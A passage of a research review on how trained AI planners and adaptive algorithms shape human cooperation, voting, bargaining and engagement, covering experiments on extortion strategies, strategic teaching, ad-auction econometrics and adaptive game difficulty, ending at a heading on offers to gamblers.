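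After each round, the planner recommended making or breaking particular links, and the people concerned could accept or refuse. McKee and colleagues compared it with three alternatives:

| Links between players | People | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never change | 176 | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 208 | 13 | 57.0% |
| Recommendations that separate cooperators from defectors | 176 | 11 | 61.2% |
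| Trained planner | 208 | 13 | 77.7% |

Across all the groups, cooperation started at 69.5% on average. Most of the 35-point gap between the planner and the fixed network therefore comes from preventing a decline, and only about 8 points from raising cooperation above its starting level.

The trained planner nearly always recommended breaking links between two defectors and making links between two cooperators. Early in the game, it also recommended many links between defectors and cooperators, and later it recommended breaking more of them. Earlier researchers had mostly tried to keep defectors away from cooperators instead, partly as a punishment.

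As a result, cooperators formed a well-connected core, and defectors tended to be at the edge with a few neighbours who nearly all cooperated. A defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 0.40 a round, while a cooperator with ten neighbours, seven of whom cooperate, earns 0.20. On average, defectors' payoffs never fell below cooperators' under this planner.

McKee and colleagues tested whether this pattern was enough by writing a simple "encouragement" rule that uses only the round number and the two players' last choices. For example, the probability that it recommends breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector is 4.8% in round one and 72.2% in the final round. In 14 new groups, the rule raised cooperation about as much as the trained planner had.

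The planner's networks also had unusually many links, but the extra links alone don't seem to explain the higher cooperation. Cooperation fell when another program made about as many links without regard to people's choices, and fell even faster when a program made as many links as it could.

A planner can produce cooperation this high without deep learning. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, added hand-programmed bots that influenced people's choice of partners, and cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. McKee and colleagues based their separating rule on this work, but the rule did much worse in their experiment. The two studies had different set-ups, so their final percentages aren't directly comparable. Training did help McKee and colleagues find a different strategy, which they could then write as a simple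 rule.

### Combining pools and networks in simulation

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) combines the two problems. Each of 50 simulated players has a resource pool that they share with their neighbours, and a planner divides each pool. Players sometimes copy a neighbour's strategy, more often when the neighbour is earning more. If the neighbour earned one unit more than the player in the last step, the player copies them with 73% probability.

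Equal sharing again led to collapse, and proportional sharing left about half the players unable to cooperate. On networks with a few very well-connected players, the trained planner raised cooperation to nearly 100% over 200 steps. Training succeeded in seven of eight attempts when Koster and colleagues' simple rule guided its early stages. All eight attempts failed when only the equal and proportional rules guided those stages.

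Oin and colleagues also distilled their planner into a formula that takes into account how many links a player has and how much the players around them own. On new networks and over 20,000 steps, the formula held up on all four kinds of network tested, while the planner's results worsened on two. This suggests that a distilled rule can be more reliable than the planner it came from. But the simulated players only copy whoever earns more. They have no sense of fairness and can't work out what the planner is doing, so the results don't show how people would respond.

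### A planner that aims to win votes

In the voting study, four people played an investment game in which one received 10 coins each round and the other three received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the group. They decided how much to put into a joint fund, which grew by 60% and was then divided by a "referee". After ten rounds under each of two referees, players voted for the one they wanted for a final four rounds.

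Koster and colleagues used three ideas from political philosophy as rivals for the planner. Suppose the richer player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the others have 4 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 17 to 27.2 coins, and the rules divide it as follows:

| Rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
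| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player puts in 5 coins and gets 3.9 back. In an earlier experiment, poorer players quickly learned to contribute more under this rule, but richer players didn't, which left less for everyone to share.

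The planner practised on virtual players who voted as well as contributed. In pilot games, the best predictor of people's votes was how much each referee had paid them relative to the coins they started with, so the virtual players voted on that basis. The planner ended up with a rule similar to the liberal egalitarian one, except that it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. This is how people voted:

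| Rival | Share of votes for the planner's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Planner trained on self-interested virtual players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The human referees were 61 former players who practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote. They gave poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had. The planner's closest contest was with the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal groups, the planner won 47.4% of the votes against that rule, not significantly different from a tie.

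One planner was trained on virtual players that learned to maximise their own earnings instead of imitating people, and its results show why it helps to start from records of real people. When endowments were unequal, this planner gave nearly everything to the three poorer players, presumably because they held three of the four votes. With real people, the richer player soon stopped contributing, and the poorer players lost out too. When everyone started with the same amount, this planner did as well as the one trained on virtual players that imitated people.

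Tacchetti and colleagues describe a similar problem with the AI Economist, a planner that set taxes for artificial agents. Few real governments would consider its policy, which taxed all incomes at more than 50% and low incomes at up to 80%.

### Who chooses the objective

The planner's objective determines whom it helps. In the common-pool study, Koster and colleagues chose total earnings as the objective, so how the players divided those earnings did not directly affect the planner's score. Players then preferred a rule that produced greater equality. McKee and colleagues scored their planner on players' earnings and the quality of its recommendations, not on cooperation itself. Players did not help choose the objective in either study.

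Votes give players some influence over the objective, but researchers still decide who votes and how to count them. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a planner trained to win a majority could neglect a minority. In their game the poorer players were always the majority, so helping them usually won votes too. In a group with three rich players and one poor one, the same objective might produce a very different rule. Koster and colleagues suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective, much as countries protect them by law.

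Votes also measure only which of the available options people prefer. Players couldn't discuss the rules, propose changes or suggest another aim. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that democracy also depends on deliberation, institutions and representatives, and hope that language models could help people reach agreement through discussion.

### Whether people knew about the planner and could refuse it

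Everyone in these studies agreed to take part in an experiment, but they had different amounts of control once it started:

| Study | What players knew about the planner | How they could resist it |
|---|---|---|
| Common pool | A "manager" divided the pool; in later experiments, also its aim | Return less |
| Links | It recommended links | Refuse a recommendation |
| Votes | One of two "referees" divided the fund | Contribute less, or vote for the other referee |

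In the common-pool game, a player the manager had excluded couldn't do anything until the next offer. Players in McKee and colleagues' study had more freedom because they could refuse any link, but they couldn't switch the planner off. The researchers suggest that future studies let people leave the planner's influence altogether.

Voters had the most direct control, because the chance of playing the last four rounds under a referee equalled its share of the group's votes. But they didn't know which referee was an AI. The preprint of the voting study, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), shows that players saw the referees only as "A" and "B", each with its own colour and symbol. Koster and colleagues accept that some people might have chosen human referees if they had known. The votes therefore show which rule people liked, but not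 whether they would accept an AI designing it.

### Changing incentives or exploiting a bias

A planner can raise cooperation by making it more rewarding, or by relying on a tendency to cooperate even when it isn't in people's interest. One way to tell these apart is to explain the planner's method to people and see whether it still works. RaCaS would probably stop working, since anyone who knew where it hid the other side's rewards could collect them.

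People earned more under the simple common-pool rule than under the proportional rule, even though they had read how it worked before they played. The rule mainly changes incentives, because returning more raises a player's next offer whenever the pool is low. But it doesn't depend on incentives alone, since a free-rider can still profit when others rebuild the pool.

McKee and colleagues' planner is a less clear case. Defectors earned at least as much as cooperators on average, so money alone doesn't explain why people switched to cooperating. They suggest that fairness and conformity also mattered: someone whose neighbours all cooperate may feel bad about taking advantage of them, or may just copy them. Cooperating with two neighbours also costs less than cooperating with ten. These motives aren't necessarily biases, and many people would be happy to act on them. But nobody has tested whether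 the planner would work as well if people knew why it had given them such cooperative neighbours.

Influences that leave incentives unchanged may also wear off. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) gave people in a common-pool game a default amount to take. A low default reduced how much they took and a high one increased it, but both effects were temporary, and the low default's faded faster. In Koster and colleagues' Experiment 4, by contrast, the planner's advantage grew over three games. McKee and colleagues' groups played only one game of 15 rounds, which is too short to show whether people would keep cooperating with neighbours who earned less than they could by defecting.

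## How people punish, adapt to and shape algorithms

The trained adversaries and planners relied on models of how people had behaved before. But people can also refuse a deal that pays them, work out how an algorithm tends to behave, or deliberately teach it something. Most experiments on this use games that mix competition and cooperation, so people can gain by giving in but can also threaten to refuse.

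### A strategy that makes giving in pay

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Under the usual scoring, both earn 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Defecting always earns more points in a single round, but players who meet repeatedly can reward or punish each other.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that let one player fix a relation between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the other player does. They call these *zero-determinant* strategies, after a step in the proof where a determinant becomes zero. An extortionate strategy fixes this relation:

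user's average − 1 = χ × (other player's average − 1)

Both sides measure what a player gains compared with mutual defection, which earns 1. The extortion factor χ is greater than 1, so the user always gains χ times as much as the other player. The user only has to remember the last round. Press and Dyson give an example with χ = 3:

| Last round | User's points | Other's points | (User's − 1) − 3 × (other's − 1) | Chance that the user cooperates next |
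|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 22/26 |
| Only the user cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 13/26 |
| Only the other cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the user's last move, counted as 1 for cooperation or 0 for defection, plus the fourth column divided by 26. In general, the amount added must be the same linear function of the two players' points in all four cases, and every result must be a valid probability. In this example, any divisor of 13 or more would work.

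Over a long game, the user's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so the adjustments must average zero. The fourth column must then average zero too, which gives the relation above. This argument holds however the other player chooses, and Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory wouldn't help that player.

If the other player always defects, the user soon stops cooperating and both earn 1. If the other player cooperates at random half the time, the user averages 2.56 and the other player 1.52. If the other player always cooperates, the user averages 3.73 and the other player 1.91. A learner who cares only about their own score should therefore move toward full cooperation, even though it earns them 1.91 here and would earn them 3 against a fair partner. Press and Dyson simulated learners that improved their scores in small steps, and all of them ended up cooperating fully,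 but there is no proof that this always happens. As the user gets greedier and χ grows, the most the other player can earn falls toward 1, which leaves them little reason to cooperate.

A related strategy sets the other player's score directly. If the user cooperates with probability 0.8 after both cooperated, 0.4 after only one did and 0.2 after neither did, the other player averages exactly 2 points, whatever they do. The user can choose any score from 1 to 3 and change it slowly over time. Press and Dyson suggest tying the score to some arbitrary feature of the other player's last 1,000 moves, which would steer a learner toward whatever behaviour the user wanted.

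A player who realises that the user could change strategy may refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept the split or reject it, leaving both with nothing. But refusing is pointless if the user has fixed the strategy and is no longer there to change it.

### When people refused and when they gave in

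In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students play 60 rounds against a program, without telling them whether the opponent was a person or a computer. Half of them faced an extortionate program and half a *generous* one. A generous strategy also fixes a relation between the two players' scores, but it measures them from the mutual cooperation score of 3. When the scores fall below 3, the program takes most of the shortfall. In theory, the students would earn most against either program by always cooperating.

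| | Extortionate programs | Generous programs |
|---|---|---|
| Students' cooperation, all rounds | 34.2% | 67.7% |
| First ten rounds | 30.3% | 53.0% |
| Last ten rounds | 39.7% | 76.0% |
| Students who always cooperated in the last ten | under 14% | over 63% |
| Students who never cooperated in the last ten | a third | 1 in 30 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but less than the generous programs did. The harsher of the two extortionate programs earned €0.19 a round, while its opponents earned about €0.13. The most generous program earned €0.24 and its opponents about €0.28.

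Refusing to cooperate cost the students money. When a student cooperated 10 percentage points less often with the harsher extortion program, the student lost about 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues call this costly punishment. More than half of the students said a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

However, much of the difference could arise because students tended to copy the opponent's last move. They cooperated 81.1% of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. Someone who followed these two rates against all four programs would cooperate about 37% of the time with the extortioners and 63% with the generous programs, close to the observed rates. The extortioners defected in the first round and never cooperated after both players had defected, so anyone who mostly copied them would often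 get stuck in mutual defection. Students may have wanted to enforce fairness, but they could also have resisted extortion by copying, without recognising it.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, gave 256 students the harsher extortioner or the more generous program from that experiment. They varied the number of rounds and whether students knew that they were playing a computer. The table shows which program scored more:

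| | Students knew | Students didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 60 rounds | No significant difference | Generous |
| 500 rounds | Extortionate | Generous |

In the long games where students knew, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous program 2.26. Students' cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100, and in the last 60 rounds the extortioner averaged more than the 3 points a round available from mutual cooperation. The fixed relations between the scores imply that students earned about 1.65 points a round against the extortioner and 2.75 against the generous program.

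Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to demand fairness from a machine, and that 60 rounds are too few to learn how a partly random opponent responds. Students may also have assumed that a program wouldn't change its strategy, and so seen no point in holding out. The experiment can't separate this assumption from a weaker demand for fairness, because nobody told the students whether the program's strategy was fixed.

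Refusing to give in makes more sense against a person. *Extortion a prosocial strategy* (Milinski, 2021) notes that refusing to cooperate in a repeated game might improve later offers, unlike rejecting an unfair offer in a single ultimatum game. But this pressure can fail if the extortioner has something else to gain. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), extortion between volunteers continued when the player who finished ahead received a bonus. Unequal power has a similar effect. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), extortionate players gained substantially compared with other players under the same conditions.

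### People who teach learning algorithms

Extortion programs never change their strategy, but people can try to steer a program that learns. Economists call this *strategic teaching*. The borrowers in the lending game did it by repaying their early loans.

Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, tested whether people do this to algorithms. In their game, two firms sell the same product for 40 rounds, and each chooses how much to produce. The more they produce in total, the lower the price:

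profit = (108 − own quantity − other firm's quantity) × own quantity

The price can't fall below zero, so a firm never loses more than its production cost of 1 per unit. At equilibrium, each firm makes 36 units and earns 1,296. If one firm commits to 54 units, the other's best reply is 27, and the first earns 1,458 while the second earns 729. A person can therefore gain by holding production at 54 until the computer learns to produce less.

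The 681 participants, most of them playing online, knew that a computer with a fixed algorithm ran the other firm, but not which algorithm. The table gives average quantities in the main online version:

| Computer's rule | How it chose its quantity | Person | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | Best reply to the person's last quantity | 52.0 | 27.8 |
| Fictitious play | Best reply to all the person's past quantities | 46.1 | 31.9 |
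| Trial and error | Kept moving up or down by 4 while profit rose, otherwise reversed | 49.0 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Favoured quantities that had earned well, and those close to them | 47.5 | 35.7 |
| Imitation | Copied whichever firm had earned more in the last round | 46.4 | 48.4 |

Both firms make the same profit per unit, so the one that produces more earns more as long as the price is above cost. On average, people earned substantially more than every program except the one that imitated.

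People took control of the best-response program almost at once. They had to be more patient against fictitious play, which changes more slowly, and that program earned more than any other. Among people who played the best-response program a second time, the share who used the tactic of producing at least 50 units in nearly every round rose from 19% to 32%.

One participant found something better than a constant quantity, a cycle of four:

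| Person's quantity | Computer's reply to the previous quantity | Person's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

The participant floods the market at a small loss, which drives the computer out for a round, and then earns high profits for three rounds while the computer returns. Profit averages 1,520, which is more than playing a constant 54 can earn and within 2 points of the best possible cycle. The participant commented "tried to trick him" and, after a later game, "tricked him".

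Dürsch and colleagues also simulated a player who always knew the computer's next quantity, including its random variation, but ignored how its own current choice would affect later rounds. People who had played before earned more than this simulated player against computers using best response, trial and error, or reinforcement learning. Steering the computer can therefore earn more than predicting it in this game, whereas the reverse is true in matching pennies.

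Nobody could teach the imitator to give way. If a person makes 54 units and the imitator makes 27, the person earns twice as much, so the imitator copies the 54 in the next round and both earn nothing. The imitator earned more than people on average, but both sides earned very little, so a rule that is hard to exploit isn't necessarily profitable.

The reinforcement learner was the least reliable opponent. Nine of the ten highest scores came from games against it, but people earned less against it on average than against any other rule except imitation. It sometimes got stuck at a very low quantity by chance, and the best player was lucky enough to face it when this happened.

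People seem to steer programs harder than they steer each other. In a similar earlier experiment between people, average quantities were about 9% below equilibrium, while people facing computers averaged 33% above it. Participants may have held back against other people because they wanted to be fair or feared retaliation. Laboratory participants also produced less when their pay depended on their profits, averaging 42 units compared with 48 among those who received a fixed payment.

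Best response and fictitious play best described people playing other people, but they were the worst of the five rules at describing people playing computers. A learner model trained on games between people could therefore be wrong about how people will treat a known algorithm.

### When both sides keep adjusting

The computer in the market game learned but was not designed to influence the person. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) studied machines that adapted in three ways. In each experiment, 20 people moved a mouse or a finger on a touchscreen to make a bar as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the position of the mouse or finger and on a number the machine chose. The machine was set to minimise a different quantity. Participants saw only the bar.

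In the first experiment, the machine adapted its action during each trial by gradient descent, repeatedly moving in the direction that lowered its loss. When it adapted very slowly, play settled near the Nash equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its action alone. When it adapted very fast, play moved to the outcome that the person would get by committing first, and the person gained. Like the best-response firm, a machine that responds instantly is easy to lead.

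The machine in the second experiment adapted a *policy*, a rule that calculated its action from the person's. It ran trials in pairs, shifting its action by a constant between them to measure the person's response, and then chose the best policy given that response. As people adapted in turn, the two policies moved over ten repetitions toward a point where each side correctly predicted how the other would respond and made its best reply. This outcome, too, was better for the person and worse for the machine. The policies changed significantly in the statistical sense, but the actions did not.

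In the third experiment, the machine varied how strongly its action depended on the person's, measured the effect on its cost, and kept changing its policy in the direction that lowered this cost. It reached the outcome that was best for it, which left the person worse off. By the end, its costs weren't significantly different from the lowest possible, although with only 20 people the test could have missed a small gap.

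A simplified version shows how this can happen to someone who responds as well as they can. Let h be the person's action and m the machine's. As in the experiment, the machine's cost is ½m² − hm + h², which is lowest when both actions are 0. Suppose the person's cost is (h − 1)² + (m − 2)², so they would like h to be 1 and m to be 2.

| | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
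| Nash equilibrium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Machine responds instantly | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| Machine always plays m = −h/2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Under the last policy, moving toward 1 lowers the first part of the person's cost but pushes m further from 2, which raises the second part by at least as much. The person's total cost is 5 + 1.25h², which is lowest when they stay at 0. They are free to move and are making no mistake, but the machine has changed the cost of each move.

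The machine in the third experiment had no model of the person and never estimated what they wanted. It found its policy by trial and error, using only its own cost. Unlike a trained adversary, it needed no records of earlier participants to start. However, feedback in this task was immediate, and each side chose only a single number.

In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the first kind of experiment online, with 30 people in each version. Faster adaptation again moved play toward the outcome that favoured the person, and the machine's cost stayed about the same.

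The display also varied between participants. Some saw a circle whose size showed their current cost, and others saw a grid of shaded dots showing what nearby positions would cost. The grid moved play back toward the Nash equilibrium, which was worse for people in this game. This may be because the grid showed what each position would cost if the machine's action stayed the same. Someone who followed it would ignore how the machine was about to respond, while someone with only the circle had to move to see how their cost changed.

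### Cooperating with a known algorithm

People might treat an algorithm differently because of what it is or because of how it behaves. *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024) separated these two reasons. Its 1,847 online participants played ten repeated prisoner's dilemmas against one of three kinds of opponent and knew which kind. Some played other people. Others played an *imitator*, which copied the choices of earlier participants in similar situations. The rest played an *optimiser*, a reinforcement learner trained to earn as much as possible against the imitator.

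After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability. Cooperation is riskier when the game is likely to end soon, because there is less time to recover the loss if the other player defects. For the payoffs in this experiment, a theory based on that risk predicts cooperation only when the probability is above 0.583. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round, leaving out their first three games:

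| Chance of another round | Against people | Against the imitator | Against the optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 41% | 26% | 10% |
| 0.55 | 53% | 31% | 8% |
| 0.85 | 77% | 65% | 57% |

The imitator behaved almost exactly like the people it copied, so the drop between the first two columns must come mainly from participants knowing that their opponent was an algorithm. But the researchers didn't pay out the algorithms' earnings, and participants usually assume this, so defecting against an algorithm took money from nobody. People might cooperate more with an algorithm that earned money for someone.

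In the shorter games, the optimiser always defected in the first round, and people soon learned to do the same. In the longer games, at 0.85, it always cooperated in the first round, yet people cooperated with it less than with each other. People averaged 87 points a round against the optimiser, close to the 90 available from mutual cooperation, while it averaged 56. The imitator, which wasn't designed to maximise anything, averaged 63 against people.

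This is probably because the optimiser was trained against a simulation of people playing other people, and real participants treated a self-declared profit-maximiser differently. Blonski and colleagues could have retrained it on games in which people knew what they were playing against, as the designers of the trained adversaries proposed for a similar problem.

An algorithm may also get people to cooperate by communicating its intentions. Researchers first tested S++, a program that had done well against other algorithms in a wide range of repeated games. When it played with people, both sides cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds, though people didn't cooperate consistently with each other either. The researchers then built S#, a version of S++ that could exchange short messages with its partner before each round. S# chose its messages from a fixed list, based on the strategy it was following,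 and used its partner's messages to decide what to do next.

Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#. Pairs of S# programs did even better. Once both sides were cooperating, S# rarely stopped, and it usually did what it had proposed, whereas many people broke agreements. But the researchers hid the partner's identity, and many participants couldn't tell S# from a person, so the results don't show whether messages would overcome people's reluctance to cooperate with an opponent they know is an algorithm.

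### What makes people resist

In these experiments, knowing that the opponent was a program made people more willing to give in to extortion in long games, less willing to cooperate in the shorter prisoner's dilemmas, and apparently more aggressive in the market game. One possible explanation for all three effects is that people who know they face a program may worry less about fairness to either side and concentrate on what they earn. They earn more by cooperating with an extortioner whose strategy is fixed and by overproducing against a firm that gives way.

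Experience also helps people find the response that earns them the most, whoever else benefits from it. The extortioner came out ahead only after hundreds of rounds, while people who played the market game a second time generally earned more. More time therefore protects people only when their best response isn't the one the algorithm is designed to elicit.

People are more likely to object to unfair treatment if they can see it. Students playing the prisoner's dilemma saw each defection, and many defected in return. Participants in the adaptive-machine experiments saw only their own cost, so they couldn't tell that the machine was doing well at their expense. Showing them both costs would test whether they would accept a worse result to avoid rewarding the machine.

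People who suspect an algorithm also need a way to respond to it. Warning rock-paper-scissors players about a predictor made no significant difference, perhaps because they had no easy way to play more randomly. In the market game, producing more was a simple and profitable response. Chasnov and colleagues suggest that a person could reduce the machine's advantage by reasoning about policies too, though the machine could then go a step further. They saw no sign of people trying to reason about policies.

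The only way to resist an extortioner is to refuse to cooperate. With an extortion factor of 3, someone who stops cooperating altogether loses 0.91 points a round, and the program loses 2.73. The person gains nothing from this if the program runs unchanged forever, but it could work if whoever runs the program watches its earnings and replaces it when they fall.

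## Learning and steering in deployed systems

Outside the laboratory, people may deal with the same system for months and have far more at stake than a few cents. But researchers rarely control what a company's system shows people, and often they can't see it. Studies of advertisers and social media users give some support to the claim that people in real systems learn by rules like those in the models. There is much less evidence that systems in games, gambling and gig work use those rules to steer people.

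### What an advertiser's bids reveal

Search engines hold an auction for advertising space each time someone searches. On Microsoft's Bing, advertisers bid an amount per click, and the auction ranks them by their bid multiplied by a quality score. For each click, an advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position. Microsoft sees the bids but not what a click is worth to the advertiser, which is needed to calculate the advertiser's regret.

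*Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) infers how much a click is worth to an advertiser by assuming that the advertiser's regret is small. Suppose an advertiser's bids brought 100 clicks for £50 over a week, and Bing's records show that a constant higher bid would have brought 140 clicks for £110. The 40 extra clicks would have cost £1.50 each. A constant lower bid would have brought 60 clicks for £20, saving 75p on each click given up. The advertiser has no regret about either alternative if a click is worth between 75p and £1.50.

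Sometimes no value per click would make the advertiser's bid the best choice. Suppose the bid brought 100 clicks for £50, while a higher bid would have brought 120 for £60 and a lower one 90 for £40. The higher bid would have been better if a click was worth over 50p, and the lower one if it was worth under £1, so at any value at least one of them beats the actual bid. The method then picks the value that makes the regret smallest. At 67p a click, both alternatives would have earned £20 and the advertiser actually earned £16.67, so the regret is 17% of the best result.

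Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to nine Bing accounts over one week. In a typical account, about 30% of the listings (individual ads) had almost no regret. Regret for the rest was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%, so the average across all listings was roughly 14%. The advertisers bid about 60% of what the method estimated a click was worth to them.

This is weak evidence about people. Nekipelov and colleagues deliberately chose advertisers who changed their bids up to several times an hour and so probably used bidding software. The true regret may also be higher than estimated, because the method picks the value that gives the advertiser the lowest regret. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) makes this point in a study of estate agents who bid for advertising on the property website Zillow. Almost any result also fits the theory if low regret is taken to mean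 that a bidder has learned and high regret that it is still learning.

We also can't tell from low regret which rule a bidder follows. A buyer who would keep overpaying after a long free phase can have low regret, and so can a buyer whose rule protects against that scheme. We therefore can't infer from the Bing estimates how easily a seller could steer these advertisers.

### Testing the method on people with known values

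Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the method on 120 people in groups of five. Each group competed for ad positions in 1,500 auctions, one every second. The researchers randomly assigned each person in a group a different value per click (21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins), so they knew everyone's true value. Half the groups paid by a rule like Bing's. The others paid by the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, under which bidding one's true value is always best.

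The table shows how far the estimates were from the true values (the root-mean-square error, as a percentage of the value). It compares the low-regret method with methods that assume bidders have already settled on their best replies:

| Payment rule | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | Low regret | 23.4% |
| VCG | Average bid | 23.4% |
| Like Bing's | Low regret | 25.5% |
| Like Bing's | Best response to the others' bids | 28.9% |
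| Like Bing's | Equilibrium | 30.6% |

Only the difference between 25.5% and 30.6% was statistically significant. The low-regret method therefore does at least as well as the others while assuming less, but an error of about 25% is large for a seller who wants to set prices for individual bidders.

People learned during the session, since their regret per minute fell over time. But their later results depended heavily on the value they had been randomly assigned. In the second half, people with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest value lost more than 50%. Personal traits can't explain this gap, because the values were random. Nisan and Noti suggest that frustration might. A bidder with a low value does best by accepting the worst positions, but these people kept trying to win.

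High regret can therefore come from a bidder's position in the market as well as from being new to it. High regret also biases the estimates. Under the Bing-like rule, the method estimated the lowest value at 137% of its true level on average, or about 29 coins instead of 21. A seller who relied on this estimate might set a minimum price of 25 coins and expect the lowest-value bidders to accept it, though they would lose money on each click.

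Nisan and Noti's *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) reduces the error by averaging over all possible values, giving more weight to those with less regret. Data from real auctions pose a different problem, since many of the people who learned badly may have left and so be missing from the data. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* notes that Nisan and Noti paid their laboratory participants to stay even if frustrated, while estate agents can stop advertising on Zillow.

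### Likes and the timing of posts

The best field evidence that people themselves learn from reward comes from social media. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) analysed about a million posts by more than 4,000 people. About 850,000 of the posts came from 2,039 Instagram users who had entered a photography contest in 2014. The rest were pictures on three forums, about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening.

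The model treats likes as rewards and predicts how long a person will wait before posting again. Posting in quick succession takes effort, but waiting means going without likes. If C is the effort cost, the person's net reward is

net reward per day = (likes per post − C / days waited) / days waited

Average reward is highest when the wait between posts is 2C divided by the number of likes per post. With C = 20, someone who gets 20 likes per post should post every two days, and someone who gets 40 should post every day. The model's learner adjusts its wait without using this formula. It keeps a running estimate of its average reward, and if it waits longer than last time and the result is better than expected, it tends to wait longer in future.

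For about 70% of the Instagram users, this model fitted better than one with a constant average wait, and it did at least as well on the forums. When a person's estimated reward rate was high, the gap before the next Instagram post was about 18% (roughly eight hours) shorter. On the forums it was 8% to 18% shorter. One of the four types of user that Lindström and colleagues identified hardly responded to likes.

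A model that assumes a constant wait between posts is easy to outperform, because anyone's posting rate can change with holidays or a new hobby. The estimated reward rate also depends partly on the person's earlier waits, so bursts of posting could create some of the link between reward rate and posting. To address this, Lindström and colleagues tested whether adding past likes improved predictions based on past waits alone, and it did on all four sites. This still doesn't prove that likes cause posting, because a person going through an enthusiastic period could post more often and also take better pictures, which get more likes.

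In one experiment, 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. The researchers gave each post 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, and presented the likes as coming from other participants. People waited 10.9% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

Likes do affect how often people post, but the effect was small. The average number of likes more than tripled between the two conditions, from 4.5 to 14.5. Someone who maximised the net reward above would have cut their waits by more than two-thirds, but participants cut theirs by about a tenth. They had little time to adjust, and making a meme takes a while however many likes it earns. Still, a platform that tried to control posting through likes alone might have little effect on most users. The studies covered only people who post, and didn't test whether any platform adjusts likes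 to influence them.

### A game that gets easier when players lose interest

One company adapted rewards to individual players and tested the effect in a randomised trial. Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025), in *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*, analysed the results for about 330,000 players of a free mobile puzzle game. Players match coloured pieces to pass each level and can pay for extras that make it easier. After level 40, and every 20 levels from then on, they must either wait five days or pay about $1 to continue at once.

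Every midnight, the system counted how many rounds each player in the treatment group had played in the past week. For players below 20, it made the game easier for the next 24 hours by raising the chance that same-coloured pieces would appear together. The increase was 20% for the most active of these players and 100% for those who had played five rounds or fewer. Special pieces that clear more of the board also became more common. The control group played at the normal difficulty. The trial lasted a little over seven weeks.

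Players bought less during the easier rounds, but they played more, were more likely to come back, and spent more in total in both the short and the long run. Ascarza and colleagues suggest that players who were making progress were more willing to pay to get past the five-day wait. Spending rose most among people who had paid before.

The system used much the same tactic as the trained adversary in the bandit task, which rewarded the target more often when a player strayed from it. But the system needed only a count of rounds, not a model of the learner. A player who understood the rule could have exploited it by playing less for a week to get an easier game.

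Randomisation deals with self-selection, because the players in both groups had passed level 20 and then become less active. But the trial compared an adaptive, easier game with an ordinary one, so it can't show how much the adaptation mattered. Making the game easier for everyone might have worked just as well. The trial also doesn't show that the effect came through learning. Winning may have taught players to expect more wins, or they may have just enjoyed the easier rounds. The company could have tested this by returning everyone to normal difficulty. The effect should then have faded gradually if it came from a learned preference, but ended at once if players had only enjoyed the easier rounds.

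### Offers to gamblers

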